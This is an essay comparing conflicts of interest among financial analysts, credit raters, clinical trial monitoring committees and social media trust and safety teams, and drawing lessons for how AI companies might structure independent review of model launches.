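Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when one client, the investment firm Archegos, could not cover its losses on a handful of shares. The bank had earned less than $20 million from Archegos the year before. Its board commissioned the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and published the law firm's report that July.

Archegos was a client of the bank's prime services unit, which lends to hedge funds and similar investors. The unit had its own risk team, led by a former salesman who had handled the bank's relationship with Archegos. A separate credit risk department outside the unit was supposed to provide a second check.

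Both teams knew well before the collapse that Archegos had gone far over its risk limits. In February 2021 the unit proposed that Archegos put up more collateral, but Archegos kept postponing the discussion. In March, while still waiting for that discussion, the bank paid Archegos about $2.4 billion as Archegos's positions rose in value. The lawyers found no fraud by bank staff and concluded that the bank had the systems to spot the danger. They blamed people in both teams for failing to act on the risks they could see, and also cited inexperience and a shortage of senior staff.

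Much of this does not depend on hindsight, because employees had recorded the breaches of the limits before the losses. The effect of the risk manager's sales background is harder to establish. He may have trusted a client he knew, but the credit risk department had no such history with Archegos and did not force a decision either. Other banks also had heavy losses, including more than $2 billion at Nomura. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Archegos's founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud, after prosecutors argued that the firm had lied to its banks about its investments. A gatekeeper with no commercial ties would also have had to detect those lies.

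The lawyers could reconstruct so much only because the bank had set numerical limits and recorded each breach. If the risk team had just written that the exposure seemed acceptable, the lawyers would have found it much harder to tell whether the team had softened its judgement or made an honest mistake. Investigators will face the same difficulty at AI companies that clear a model on an overall judgement of its risks.

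## Analysts and credit raters who were barred from selling

Stock analysts at American investment banks used to advise investors on which shares to buy while helping their employers win business from the companies that issued those shares. In 2003 regulators made ten large banks separate the two jobs, and two more banks settled on similar terms the next year. Researchers could then compare analysts' judgements before and after the separation.

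A company can sell its shares whatever an analyst thinks of them, so an analyst is not quite a gatekeeper. A "sell" rating is the closest an analyst can come to blocking a share sale, and it can lose the analyst's bank a client.

### How analysts helped to win deals

Investment banks earn fees by selling companies' new shares to investors and by advising on mergers. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes allegations by investigators that analysts joined bankers in pitching to companies for business and in marketing deals to investors at roadshows. The investigators also alleged that bankers implicitly promised companies favourable research and evaluated the analysts, whose pay depended partly on how much they helped the banking side.

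Henry Blodget covered internet companies for Merrill Lynch. In December 1999 he set a price target of $300 for CMGI, whose shares then traded at $120 to $160. CMGI was a regular source of banking fees. IR Impact's *Behind enemy lines* (2002) quotes an internal email in which he wrote, "This is going all the way to 5." By June 2002 the shares traded below a dollar.

Blodget may have changed his mind between the target and the email. If he held both views at once, he saw the danger and recommended the shares anyway, unlike the people in the experiments on biased judgement, who had persuaded themselves that the company was good. He later paid $4 million and accepted a permanent ban from the securities industry, without admitting or denying the charges.

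### What the settlement forbade

The Global Research Analyst Settlement cost the first ten banks more than $1.4 billion. According to a fact sheet from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, the settlement barred analysts from pitches, roadshows and other efforts to win banking business. Banks could no longer tie analysts' pay to banking revenue, even indirectly. Bankers could no longer have input into analysts' evaluations or into which companies analysts covered. Banks also had to give research and banking separate offices, budgets, reporting lines and compliance staff.

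The banks could still let analysts talk to bankers when this helped the analysts "fulfill a 'gatekeeper' role", presumably by warning colleagues about a bad deal.

Other terms made biased research easier to spot. Each bank had to publish its ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts every quarter, under the analysts' names. It also had to hire an independent monitor and, for five years, offer customers research from at least three independent firms.

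The industry's self-regulatory bodies set similar but looser rules for banks outside the settlement. In 2002 they banned paying analysts for specific deals, in 2003 they barred analysts from pitches, and in 2005 they barred them from roadshows.

### What happened to the ratings

Before the ban, banks' buy recommendations performed worse than those of independent research firms. In *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) found that from January 1996 to June 2003, shares that banks rated "buy" returned 0.031 percentage points a day less than the independent firms' choices, or almost 8 points a year, after adjustment for market movements. The gap was wider after technology shares peaked in March 2000, especially for companies that had recently sold new shares.

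Yet the banks' "hold" and "sell" advice was better than the independents' by about 4.5 percentage points a year, so their analysts were not simply worse at the job. Barber and his co-authors concluded that banks had been reluctant to downgrade shares whose prospects had worsened. The shares they did downgrade may have been the clearest cases. A safety team could similarly be right about every model it blocked but let too many others through.

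Independent firms probably differed from banks in other ways too, but the especially poor advice on companies that had recently sold shares suggests that banking business was part of the reason.

Analysts became less optimistic after the reforms, but that is weak evidence that the ban was responsible. GAO cites a study in which the ratio of "buy" to "sell" ratings fell from a peak of 35:1 to 3:1 by June 2003. Much of that fall came before the settlement, while share prices were collapsing. A better test compares affiliated analysts, whose employer did business with the company they covered, with analysts whose employer did not.

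*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared ratings by affiliated analysts with those by other analysts from November 2000 to December 2004, using September 2002 as the start of the new rules. Before the rules, affiliated analysts were more likely than others to recommend buying. Afterwards that difference largely disappeared, but they were still more reluctant to give a pessimistic rating. For AI launches, this reluctance is the more worrying finding, because a gatekeeper who stops praising a model but still hesitates to block it is not much more useful than before.

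In *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) covered a longer period, 1998 to 2009, and compared the 12 banks in the settlement with banks outside it. They counted an analyst as affiliated if the analyst's employer had sold the rated company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger. They measured how far each rating differed from the median of all analysts covering the same stock.

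Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were too optimistic at both the 12 banks and the other banks. Afterwards, the bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other banks, where affiliated analysts gave more positive ratings and fewer negative ones.

This suggests that a ban on selling is not enough, because the other banks were under much the same ban. The 12 banks had also paid large fines, attracted wide publicity and accepted stricter separation between research and investment banking. Corwin and his co-authors think the higher expected cost of biased research explains the difference, but their comparison can't separate this from the effect of the structural changes, and regulators had not chosen the 12 banks at random.

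Enforcement records from 2005 to 2010 fit the pattern, though there are few of them. According to GAO, the industry regulator acted against five settlement banks, mostly over disclosure failures, and against five others, three of which had let bankers influence analysts' pay.

The remaining bias at the 12 banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Their replacements showed none, according to Larocque's summary of the study, whereas both old and new analysts at the other banks were biased. The researchers suggest that the 12 banks changed their culture, hiring or training. Another possible explanation is that people who have promoted companies for years may not become neutral when the duty ends. If so, an AI company that separated the two jobs might do better to appoint new gatekeepers than to take promotional work away from the existing ones.

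### Why nobody could run the same test on AI launches

A bias as large as the one at the investment banks could go unnoticed for years at an AI company. Analysts publish thousands of ratings, which can be checked against later share prices. Several analysts usually cover the same company, so a researcher can also check whether the one with a conflict is unusually generous. AI companies make only a handful of major launch decisions a year, mostly in private, and even a badly judged launch will usually cause no harm. Outside evaluators sometimes test a model before release, but there is no equivalent of a median rating from a dozen firms with equal access.

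This also makes penalties less useful. Regulators could punish biased research because they could compare published ratings with private emails. If fear of punishment drove the improvement at the 12 banks, an AI company that copied only the banks' organizational structure should expect less improvement.

### What the reforms cost

Kadan and colleagues found that ratings became less informative overall after the reforms. Optimistic ratings carried more information because analysts gave them less freely, but neutral and pessimistic ones carried less. Many firms had also moved from five rating levels to three, which probably accounts for part of the loss. GAO reviewed four studies of informativeness. Three found that investors learned the same or less from a changed rating, and one found that they reacted more strongly. An investment firm told GAO that research had become more independent but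 not necessarily better.

Some of the best analysts also left the research business. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Guan, Li, Lu and Wong summarize their 2019 study of star analysts from 1995 to 2007. The share of investment banks' stars who left rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% afterwards. At one big bank, analysts' median bonus, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005, while their base salary barely changed. Share prices moved more in response to the departing stars' advice than to their replacements', so investors seem to have lost useful information.

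The end of the technology boom would have reduced bonuses anyway, but the researchers allowed for the fall in banking revenue and found no similar rise in departures among stars at firms with little or no banking business. That makes it more likely that the reforms were partly responsible.

AI companies might lose fewer people than the banks did. Banking fees paid for much of an analyst's bonus, but an AI company can pay its safety staff as much as it likes without asking them to sell. Public recognition would be harder to replace, and researchers who joined partly to speak and publish might leave if the company stopped them from doing either.

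### Which duties still bind

On 5 December 2025, the SEC agreed to end what remained of the settlement (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a federal court has since approved the change. The main bans survive because the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC, put them into a general rule in 2015. That rule, *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, covers the remaining settlement banks and more than 250 other firms.

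| Restriction | 2003 settlement | FINRA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| No pitches or roadshows | Yes | Yes |
| No pay tied to banking deals | Yes | Yes |
| No supervision or evaluation by bankers | Yes | Yes |
| Research budget outside bankers' control | Yes | Yes |
| Physical separation | Yes | Firm chooses its safeguards |
| Chaperones for talks between analysts and bankers | Often | Firm chooses |
| No retaliation for unfavourable research | Not covered | Yes |

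Banks had complained that chaperoning hindered harmless contact. One example, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), was a banker silently listening to an analyst's call with a company's managers. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that analysts might become corrupt again.

*Time to Move On*, a January 2026 reply by FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, argued that the general rule was enough. Levitt had pointed to an analyst outside the settlement who improperly sought business from a company planning to sell shares. Cook noted that analysts at several settlement banks had done the same over the same deal, and that FINRA had punished both groups. He took this as a sign that the settlement was obsolete, but it is at least as good a sign that analysts keep seeking business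 under either set of rules.

Cook was also defending his own organization's rule. The Corwin study gives some reason for doubt, since industry-wide rules had done little at banks outside the settlement. But the study's data end in 2009, six years before FINRA adopted the current version of the rule.

FINRA may loosen its research rules further. In April 2026 it said it planned to streamline them as far as the law allows, according to Free Writings & Perspectives' *FINRA Forward A Year of Progress Report Highlights Achievements* (2026). The ban on pitches looks fairly safe because, according to GAO, it comes from an act of Congress, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

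### How the barrier leaks at rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. SEC Rule 17g-5(c)(8), in force since June 2015, is stricter than most restrictions on analysts. It bars an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating if anyone who helps determine or monitor that rating also takes part in sales or marketing. It also applies if sales considerations influence anyone who helps determine or monitor the rating, even if they never speak to a client.

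According to an SEC order, Morningstar Credit Ratings broke the first part of the rule almost immediately. The company settled in 2020 for $3.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that the company's head of business development for asset-backed securities (bonds repaid from pools of loans) had encouraged and directed analysts to find possible clients and arrange marketing calls. Institutional Investor's *Morningstar Used Credit Analysts to Lure Business, Says SEC* adds that some analysts offered these prospects provisional ratings higher than competitors'.

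Morningstar's analysts had a career reason to rate the bonds generously, though they may sincerely have thought them safer than other agencies did. Managers received regular reports on the clients analysts recruited, and analysts emphasized this work in their self-evaluations, as the law firm King & Spalding (2020) pointed out. Performance reviews can thus bring back a promotional role that is in no one's job description.

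S&P Global Ratings paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a case under the same rule. It had given a client early feedback on how it would rate a mortgage-backed bond, but the feedback contained a calculation error. Over four days in August 2017, commercial staff pressed the analysts to produce a rating consistent with that feedback. The SEC concluded from the volume and urgency of the commercial staff's messages that they had become participants in the rating.

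The S&P case resembles an AI launch more closely. Sales staff could hear about a safety team's encouraging early result and promise customers a release date, and correcting the result would then mean breaking that promise. Banning safety staff from giving sales talks would not prevent this.

### Pressure on the whole firm

Even a perfect barrier between analysts and bankers leaves them working for the same company. Academics and state regulators told GAO that banks could still pay analysts out of the whole firm's profits, to which banking contributed heavily, so analysts knew that a negative rating could reduce their pay. A consumer group thought the only complete solution was to stop firms from doing both research and banking. Agrawal and Chen's *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (2008) used breakdowns of employers' revenue to measure these conflicts and found that larger conflicts went with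 more favourable recommendations.

Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, studied India, where they could see how much companies paid rating agencies for other services, such as consulting. Agencies rated companies that bought these services from them higher than other agencies rated the same companies. Those companies also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so it is unlikely that the agencies rated them higher because they had learned something reassuring about them. Both effects grew with the amount paid.

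The study did not test whether separating staff reduces the bias, and companies chose for themselves which services to buy. But the agency received the money, so barring analysts from selling would not have removed the financial incentive. A frontier developer has the same problem more acutely, because blocking its newest model may hold back the product on which much of next year's revenue depends, whereas a rating agency that disappoints one client still has thousands of others.

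## Clinical trial monitors and the power to stop a trial

A drug company testing its own product has the same kind of stake in the result as an AI company testing its own model. In many large trials, though, the drug company hands part of the gatekeeping to an outside data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who study the results while the trial is running and recommend whether to continue, change or stop it. Stopping a trial because the drug looks dangerous is equivalent to blocking an AI launch.

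### How a monitoring committee works

The sponsor of a clinical trial, the company or agency responsible for it, generally appoints the members of its data monitoring committee, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and they should have no other role in running the trial. The FDA, the American drug regulator, also considers people known to have strong views on the treatment usually unsuitable. By these standards, an AI company could not appoint its own safety lead or a prominent critic of its models to a similar committee.

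The sponsor and the committee members agree on a charter, ideally before the first patient enrols. It sets out what the committee will look at, when it will meet, who may attend and what it can recommend. Agreeing early makes it harder for anyone to change the rules to suit the results.

In a typical trial, patients are assigned at random to get the new drug or not, and neither they nor their doctors know who got it. A statistician who does know compares the groups and shows the monitoring committee the results in a closed session. The sponsor's staff can attend only an open session on matters such as recruitment and missing data. Since they haven't seen the early results, they cannot advertise promising ones or argue with the committee about disappointing ones.

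The committee can only make recommendations. Most often it recommends continuing the trial as planned. If it recommends stopping, the sponsor may override it.

Charters rarely say what happens after a data monitoring committee makes a recommendation. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13 charters, all of which made the committee advisory. Only three required the sponsor or trial leaders to respond by a deadline, and only two dealt with disagreements between them and the committee. One provided for an outside arbitrator. The other let the committee disband, but barred its members from publicly announcing their recommendation or the sponsor's decision. The sample is small because charters are hard to get. The researchers requested charters from 18 published Covid-19 trials but received only four,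 and they found three more in court records.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Committees look at the data several times, and each look raises the chance that a useless drug will appear effective by luck. In a trial designed to have a 5% chance of a false positive, applying the usual test twice raises that chance to about 8%, and applying it five times raises it to about 14%, according to DeMets, Furberg and Friedman in *Monitoring Committees*.

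In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a widely used solution that requires overwhelming evidence at the first look and close to the usual standard of evidence at the last. Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size and will end after 500 deaths, with a look after every 100. The committee calculates z, roughly the gap in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of all deaths so far. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, it considers stopping at look k only if z is above 2.04 × √(5/k). In this example, the threshold is a gap of about 46 deaths at every look.

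| Look | Deaths so far | Split needed to stop | Chance of so large a gap if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 73 to 27 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 200 | 123 to 77 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 300 | 173 to 127 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 400 | 223 to 177 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 500 | 273 to 227 | 4.1% |

If the first 100 deaths split 60 to 40 between the two groups, the difference would pass the usual 5% test in a trial whose results are analysed only once, but it is far too small to justify stopping early here.

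This boundary applies to stopping a trial because the drug works. The FDA advises that committees should usually require less proof to stop a trial when the drug seems to be doing harm. A charter can set the burden of proof before anyone knows which answer will be convenient, whereas at Thiokol it shifted the night before the launch.

Committees treat the stopping boundaries as guides. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, argues that committees should still be ready to apply them unless something unexpected, such as a new side effect, changes the balance of benefit and risk. In her view, members who ignore a boundary because they doubt the benefit is that large should have asked for a stricter one at the start.

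### How the independence rule developed

The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of five drugs in 8,341 heart attack survivors, began in 1965. At first its investigators saw the outcome data as they accumulated. The National Heart Institute, which funded the trial, was unsure how best to oversee it and commissioned the Greenberg Report, delivered in 1967. The report called for a board of senior scientists who knew the field but contributed no data to the study, calling it "almost essential".

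DeMets and colleagues recount that in 1968 the project's outside policy board recommended that investigators stop seeing the results and that a new safety committee review them instead. The committee had little independence at first, since its members were institute staff, people working on the trial and one outside statistician. However, it referred safety problems to the policy board and later added more outsiders.

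In 1979, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, expected that a trial's lead investigator would often do the monitoring. A later policy, NIH (1998), required monitoring boards for trials at several sites if the treatment carried potential risk. Under this policy, the people monitoring outcomes would ideally have no association with the trial, and the agency's institutes had to have policies for managing any conflicts of interest.

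The FDA's current guidance on data monitoring committees dates from 2006. A 2024 draft would replace it but is not yet final, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. Both are recommendations, and FDA regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients cannot give consent.

The newest international standard, ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), is looser still. It is the consolidated edition of E6(R3), which drug regulators adopted in January 2025. Under it, a sponsor "may consider" setting up an independent committee, whose members should have "managed conflicts of interest".

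Monitors' independence is therefore a strong custom with little legal force, and the sponsor often judges whether a monitor is independent. In *A Sponsor’s Best Practice and Operating Principles to Manage Data Monitoring Committees*, the drug company Novo Nordisk describes how it vets its own monitors. It found no clear definition of a conflict of interest in the regulatory guidelines, so it has to interpret the term itself. Some monitors consider the company too strict.

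### Who prepares the numbers

Independent members still depend on whoever analyses the data for them. Traditionally that was the trial's main statistician, who might work for the sponsor. In a 2004 paper in the journal *Statistics in Medicine*, Ellenberg and George introduced a debate about whether statisticians reporting to these committees should be independent of the sponsor and the trial's leaders.

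The case for independence is clearest when a trial changes partway through. Ellenberg gives the example of a heart failure trial whose leaders want to switch to measuring survival because a similar drug has just been found to save lives. If their statistician already knows that survival looks good in this trial too, critics can fairly ask whether the statistician would have quietly discouraged the switch if survival had looked bad.

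The argument against using an outsider is that they may not understand the trial well enough to notice a danger. *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*, a systematic review, found this concern in several papers. It also found writers who doubted that staff would respect an internal barrier between the people who had seen the results and everyone else. In *A major trial needs three statisticians*, Pocock proposed one statistician to help run the trial, one to sit on the committee, and a third, not employed by a commercial sponsor, who would only prepare the committee's reports.

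The FDA draft largely agrees with Pocock, but acknowledges that the statistician needs to know the trial in detail. Ellenberg also describes a cheaper compromise, in which the trial's own statistician keeps analysing the results and a colleague who has not seen them takes over if the trial's leaders want to change the design.

At an AI company, the people who run the dangerous-capability tests are in the same position as the trial statistician. If they softened the results in their summary, an outside committee that received only that summary would be judging the softened version.

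### Merck's VIGOR trial

In 1999, Merck began the VIGOR trial to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took part. That November, the trial's monitoring committee learned that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 in the similarly sized naproxen group. National Public Radio reported these figures in 2006 from documents that emerged in lawsuits. The committee let the trial continue, but later pressed Merck to plan an analysis of the heart problems.

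*What Have We Learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz et al., 2007) reports that the committee's chair received a consulting contract from Merck about two weeks before the trial ended, and that his family held about $70,000 of the company's shares. Ellenberg writes that the discovery of such financial ties to a Vioxx monitor led many people to believe he might have judged the safety data less rigorously, though nobody can prove this either way.

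He received the contract after the vote to continue, so it could have influenced him only if he already expected it. He was also one member of a committee, and the evidence was ambiguous. Vioxx reduced serious stomach problems, and without a placebo group the monitors could not tell whether Vioxx was harming hearts or naproxen was protecting them. An independent chair might well have made the same decision.

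The Vioxx trial was designed to study stomach problems, so its charter set no boundary for heart problems. Merck had some freedom over how to count heart problems, and it stopped counting them a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. Three heart attacks among Vioxx patients occurred after the earlier cut-off, and the published paper left them out.

In September 2004, monitors of a different Vioxx trial recommended stopping it because patients on the drug were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx from sale the same month. The second committee could compare the drug with a placebo, so the contrast between the two trials is not good evidence that the chair's ties mattered.

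### The AstraZeneca letter

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic disease in a large trial, mostly in the United States. That day the trial's monitors, convened by an American government institute, wrote to the company and to government agencies. They called the figures "outdated and potentially misleading", because the company had counted cases only up to mid-February. They thought more recent data suggested the vaccine was between 69% and 74% effective.

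The institute made the objection public within hours. Three days after its first announcement, AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis that put the figure at 76%.

The monitors were checking a promotional claim against data they had seen themselves. They were not trying to stop anything, and nobody in the dispute thought the trial had shown the vaccine to be unsafe. Checking the claim did not give them a dual mandate, because they had no duty to make the vaccine look good. A gatekeeper can therefore speak publicly about a product without being compromised, as long as they are not required to speak in its favour.

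Few committees have a formal role in checking such claims. Of the 13 charters that Eckstein and colleagues collected, one gave monitors a say in the published paper and another gave them a say in the submission to regulators. The researchers think monitors could do more to ensure that sponsors report results accurately. A committee with a similar complaint might have had to keep it private under the charter that banned public announcements.

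### Financial ties and votes

The best figures on conflicts of interest in drug decisions come from a different kind of committee, the panels of outside experts that the FDA asks to vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug. The FDA does not have to follow their advice. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011.

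| Member's financial ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, compared with members without ties |
|---|---|
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 times |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times, too close to distinguish from no difference |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 times |

For someone otherwise equally likely to vote either way, odds of 1.49 mean about a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor, and odds of 4.97 mean about 83%. The advisory-board figure of 4.97 is imprecise, because its reported p-value of 0.005 implies that the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 15.

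Of these ties, an advisory-board seat is closest to a promotional role, because the adviser helps the company succeed and lends it their name. But companies presumably invite experts who already think well of their products, so the votes may reflect opinions the experts held before they joined, and the study cannot separate those opinions from the effect of the seat itself. This distinction matters less to a company choosing a gatekeeper than to a researcher, because a person influenced by either one would be more inclined to approve.

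Members with ties to several companies showed no clear bias, which is in tension with the FDA's advice that trial monitors should also avoid ties to competitors. An outside evaluator who tests models for many AI developers may be less inclined to favour any one of them than an evaluator with a single client. But such an evaluator could still be too lenient towards the whole industry, and comparing votes on different companies' drugs would not reveal that kind of bias.

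### Whether monitors feel pressure

Monitors themselves report few problems. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), an American partnership that studies how to improve trials, surveyed more than 100 committee members, sponsors and statistical staff. Respondents ranked weighing a treatment's benefits against its risks as the committee's most important activity (CTTI, 2021). *Understanding the functions and operations of data monitoring committees* (Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017) reported that members generally felt able to work independently and that sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations.

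Sponsors' acceptance of nearly all recommendations is only partly reassuring, because they may accept them out of respect for the committees or because the committees avoid making unwelcome ones. Sponsors also choose whom to invite onto the committees. Many of the 22 monitors interviewed for *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* described recruitment as somewhat exclusive, which could favour people with a reputation for being easy to work with.

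One detailed account does describe pressure on monitors, from a government funder with no drug to sell. During the Women's Health Initiative, a set of large trials that included hormone therapy, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute would not let the monitors discuss their recommendations without its staff in the room. Ellenberg adds that the institute sometimes pressed them about what to recommend. According to a 2009 description of its procedures, when the institute disliked a recommendation, it worked with the committee on a revision it would accept. Many monitors also depended on government grants for their own research.

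The institute later allowed monitors to meet without its staff. Under the old procedure, it would seldom have needed to override the committee, because the committee could change its advice first, while staff were present. Removing the sales motive would not have prevented this, since the institute had other reasons to care about the outcome of a trial it was paying for.

No published study appears to compare how often independent and sponsor-linked monitors recommend stopping a trial. Such a study would be difficult for several reasons. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles*, which covered trials in children, found that papers commonly named the monitors but did not commonly report their affiliations or independence. Committees also seldom recommend stopping, so there would be few cases to compare. Sponsors may also appoint the most independent monitors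 to the riskiest trials, which would distort a simple comparison.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A trial committee can set a boundary such as O'Brien and Fleming's because it counts the same outcome in two similar groups. An AI gatekeeper usually has no comparison group and, before release, no harm to count, so test results have to serve as a proxy. A company can still decide in advance which test scores would block a release, but someone has to judge what a score means for the outside world. VIGOR is a closer match than a textbook trial because its monitors also faced a danger for which nobody had set a boundary, which is the situation where trial monitoring was weakest.

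The FDA also warns that a monitoring committee may be impractical if a trial enrols patients quickly and follows them only briefly, because little of the trial would be left to stop by the time the committee met. When monitoring is critical in such a trial, the FDA suggests pausing before each dose increase. A similar committee for AI would work best with a staged release, in which the company waits for a review before giving more people access.

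Trial monitors also sometimes recommend stopping a trial early because the drug clearly works, which can help the sponsor get it to market sooner. A committee that could only delay an AI launch would have less to offer the launch team, and the team would have less reason to be open with it.

Finding members would be harder too. Ellenberg observes that the more a scientist knows about a field, the more likely they are to have a connection with any study in it. Medicine has many universities and hospitals to recruit from, whereas much of the expertise on the most capable AI models is inside the few companies that build them. Outside members might also worry about lawsuits. Some drug companies promise to cover their monitors' legal costs, but Ellenberg points out that the monitors would then have lawyers whose main duty is to the company.

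The largest difference from AI launches is that a drug company may decline its monitors' advice but still needs a regulator's approval to sell the drug. The FDA can ask for the monitoring committee's records after the trial, and it recommends that sponsors report every safety recommendation the committee makes. A company that ignored a warning might therefore have to explain itself to the people deciding whether to approve its drug. AI companies can generally release a model without a regulator's approval, so one that ignored its monitors would risk little unless the monitors could take their objection to the public or to someone with the power to act on it.

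## Trust and safety teams at technology companies

Social media companies can release a new feature without a regulator's approval, much as AI companies can usually release a model. The employees who might stop a release often work in trust and safety teams, which write and enforce the rules on what users may post. In many companies, these teams also help review new features before launch.

Yoel Roth, who led Twitter's trust and safety team until November 2022, told a committee of the US Congress that much of the work is uncontroversial (Roth, 2023, *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*). In the second half of 2021, Twitter removed nearly 600,000 accounts for child sexual exploitation and more than 33,000 for promoting terrorism or violent extremism. The hard decisions concern posts that may be legal but that most people would not want to see, such as those that give out somebody's home address.

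Deleting a post is a much smaller decision than blocking an AI launch, and the company can restore the post the next day. Reviewing a new feature is more like reviewing an AI launch. But deleting a post or blocking a launch can anger a government, an advertiser or millions of users, and other employees are responsible for keeping those groups happy.

### One policy organization at Facebook

At Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), the people who wrote the content rules and the people who lobbied governments worked in the same policy organization under Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush. Lobbying counts as a promotional role here, though it isn't quite selling, because a lobbyist speaks for the company and depends on politicians' goodwill.

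Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, criticized this arrangement in May 2020. He argued that it is very hard to apply abstract principles when your employer also judges you on whether politicians regulate or investigate the company. He added that outside the United States, Facebook generally hired its local policy heads from the ruling party.

Monika Bickert, who ran content policy, had both jobs. She oversaw the writing and enforcement of the rules and, as Horwitz reported for Reuters, regularly served as the company's public face in controversies over political content and teenagers' mental health. After a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents in 2021, Bickert wrote that anyone who thought Facebook put profit before safety misunderstood "where our own commercial interests lie". If she was right that safety is in the company's commercial interest, the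 two jobs rarely conflict. But a gatekeeper who has to argue this in public may become slower to notice when safety and profit do conflict. No published evidence shows that this happened to Bickert.

### The dispute over enforcement in India

T. Raja Singh, a politician from India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, used Facebook to say that Rohingya Muslims should be shot and to threaten to raze mosques. According to a summary by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, moderation staff recommended in March 2020 that Facebook remove him from its platforms. Facebook still had not removed him by August, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ankhi Das, the company's most senior public policy executive in India, had opposed doing so.

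Das had warned that acting against Singh could hurt Facebook's "commercial interests" in India, according to Scroll.in's *Facebook India head rejects report of executive not taking action* (2021). India was the company's biggest market. Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook deleted anti-Muslim posts by Singh and three other Hindu nationalists only after the *Journal* asked about them.

A Facebook spokesman told the *Journal* that Das had raised concerns about the political fallout, but that her opposition was not the only reason Singh remained on the platform. In September, Ajit Mohan, the head of Facebook India, said Das was not responsible for any decisions on hate speech and that the public policy team was separate from the one that enforced the rules, India Weekly reported. He later rejected reports that she had vetoed action against Singh. Das left in October 2020, and Mohan said she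 wanted to pursue an interest in public service.

These replies are consistent with each other and with most of the *Journal*'s account. Das could have influenced the decision without formal power over it, because the people who had that power knew her view and worked in an organization that also had to stay on good terms with India's government. Nobody outside Facebook can establish whether the company would have removed Singh if Das had said nothing.

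### The December 2020 memo

That December, Cunningham (2020) collected cases like this one in *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal memo he wrote as he was leaving Facebook. He wrote that Facebook routinely asked its public policy and communications teams for their views on enforcing rules, drafting new ones and designing algorithms, and that those teams "often block changes" that could harm powerful political actors.

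Public policy staff took part in reviews of significant launches in the news feed and in recommendations. According to a colleague whom Cunningham quoted, someone vetoed a set of changes to how Facebook recommended groups in July 2020. The stated worry was that some political pages would lose traffic and accuse the company of bias during the election. In this case, the promotional side blocked a safety measure. The same could happen at an AI company, where a stronger safeguard also needs someone's approval and may annoy customers.

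Cunningham's other examples came mostly from the United States. In early 2020, public policy staff asked for reviews of several decisions to label publishers as repeat spreaders of misinformation. Most of those publishers were large and conservative, and Facebook overturned many of the labels. In one request, staff described a publisher as "extremely sensitive" and willing to complain publicly about bias.

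Cunningham proposed a "firewall". Staff who enforced existing rules would make their decisions without the public policy team, which would still manage relationships with governments and explain the decisions to them. He wrote that Facebook already worked this way in advertising policy, and compared the idea to the barrier between editors and the business side at many news organizations. Facebook usually defended the existing system by saying that policy staff supplied translation, political context and knowledge of regulatory risks. Cunningham replied that an independent team could supply these too.

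He expected little help from the Oversight Board, an outside body that Facebook had recently set up to make binding decisions on individual posts. The board had no authority over algorithms or over who counted as a repeat offender, and he thought most of the interference happened there. An outside board for AI launches would have the same weakness if it could rule on a finished model but not on the choice of tests.

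Some colleagues disagreed with Cunningham in the comments. One thought that following his advice "could hasten our own demise" and so prevent the company from doing other good. Another argued that Facebook already removed too much, and that it was contradictory to complain about executives interfering while asking the company to take stronger positions. Cunningham answered that a company could take stronger positions without being partisan, but conceded that the trade-off was hard and that his argument might not be fully coherent.

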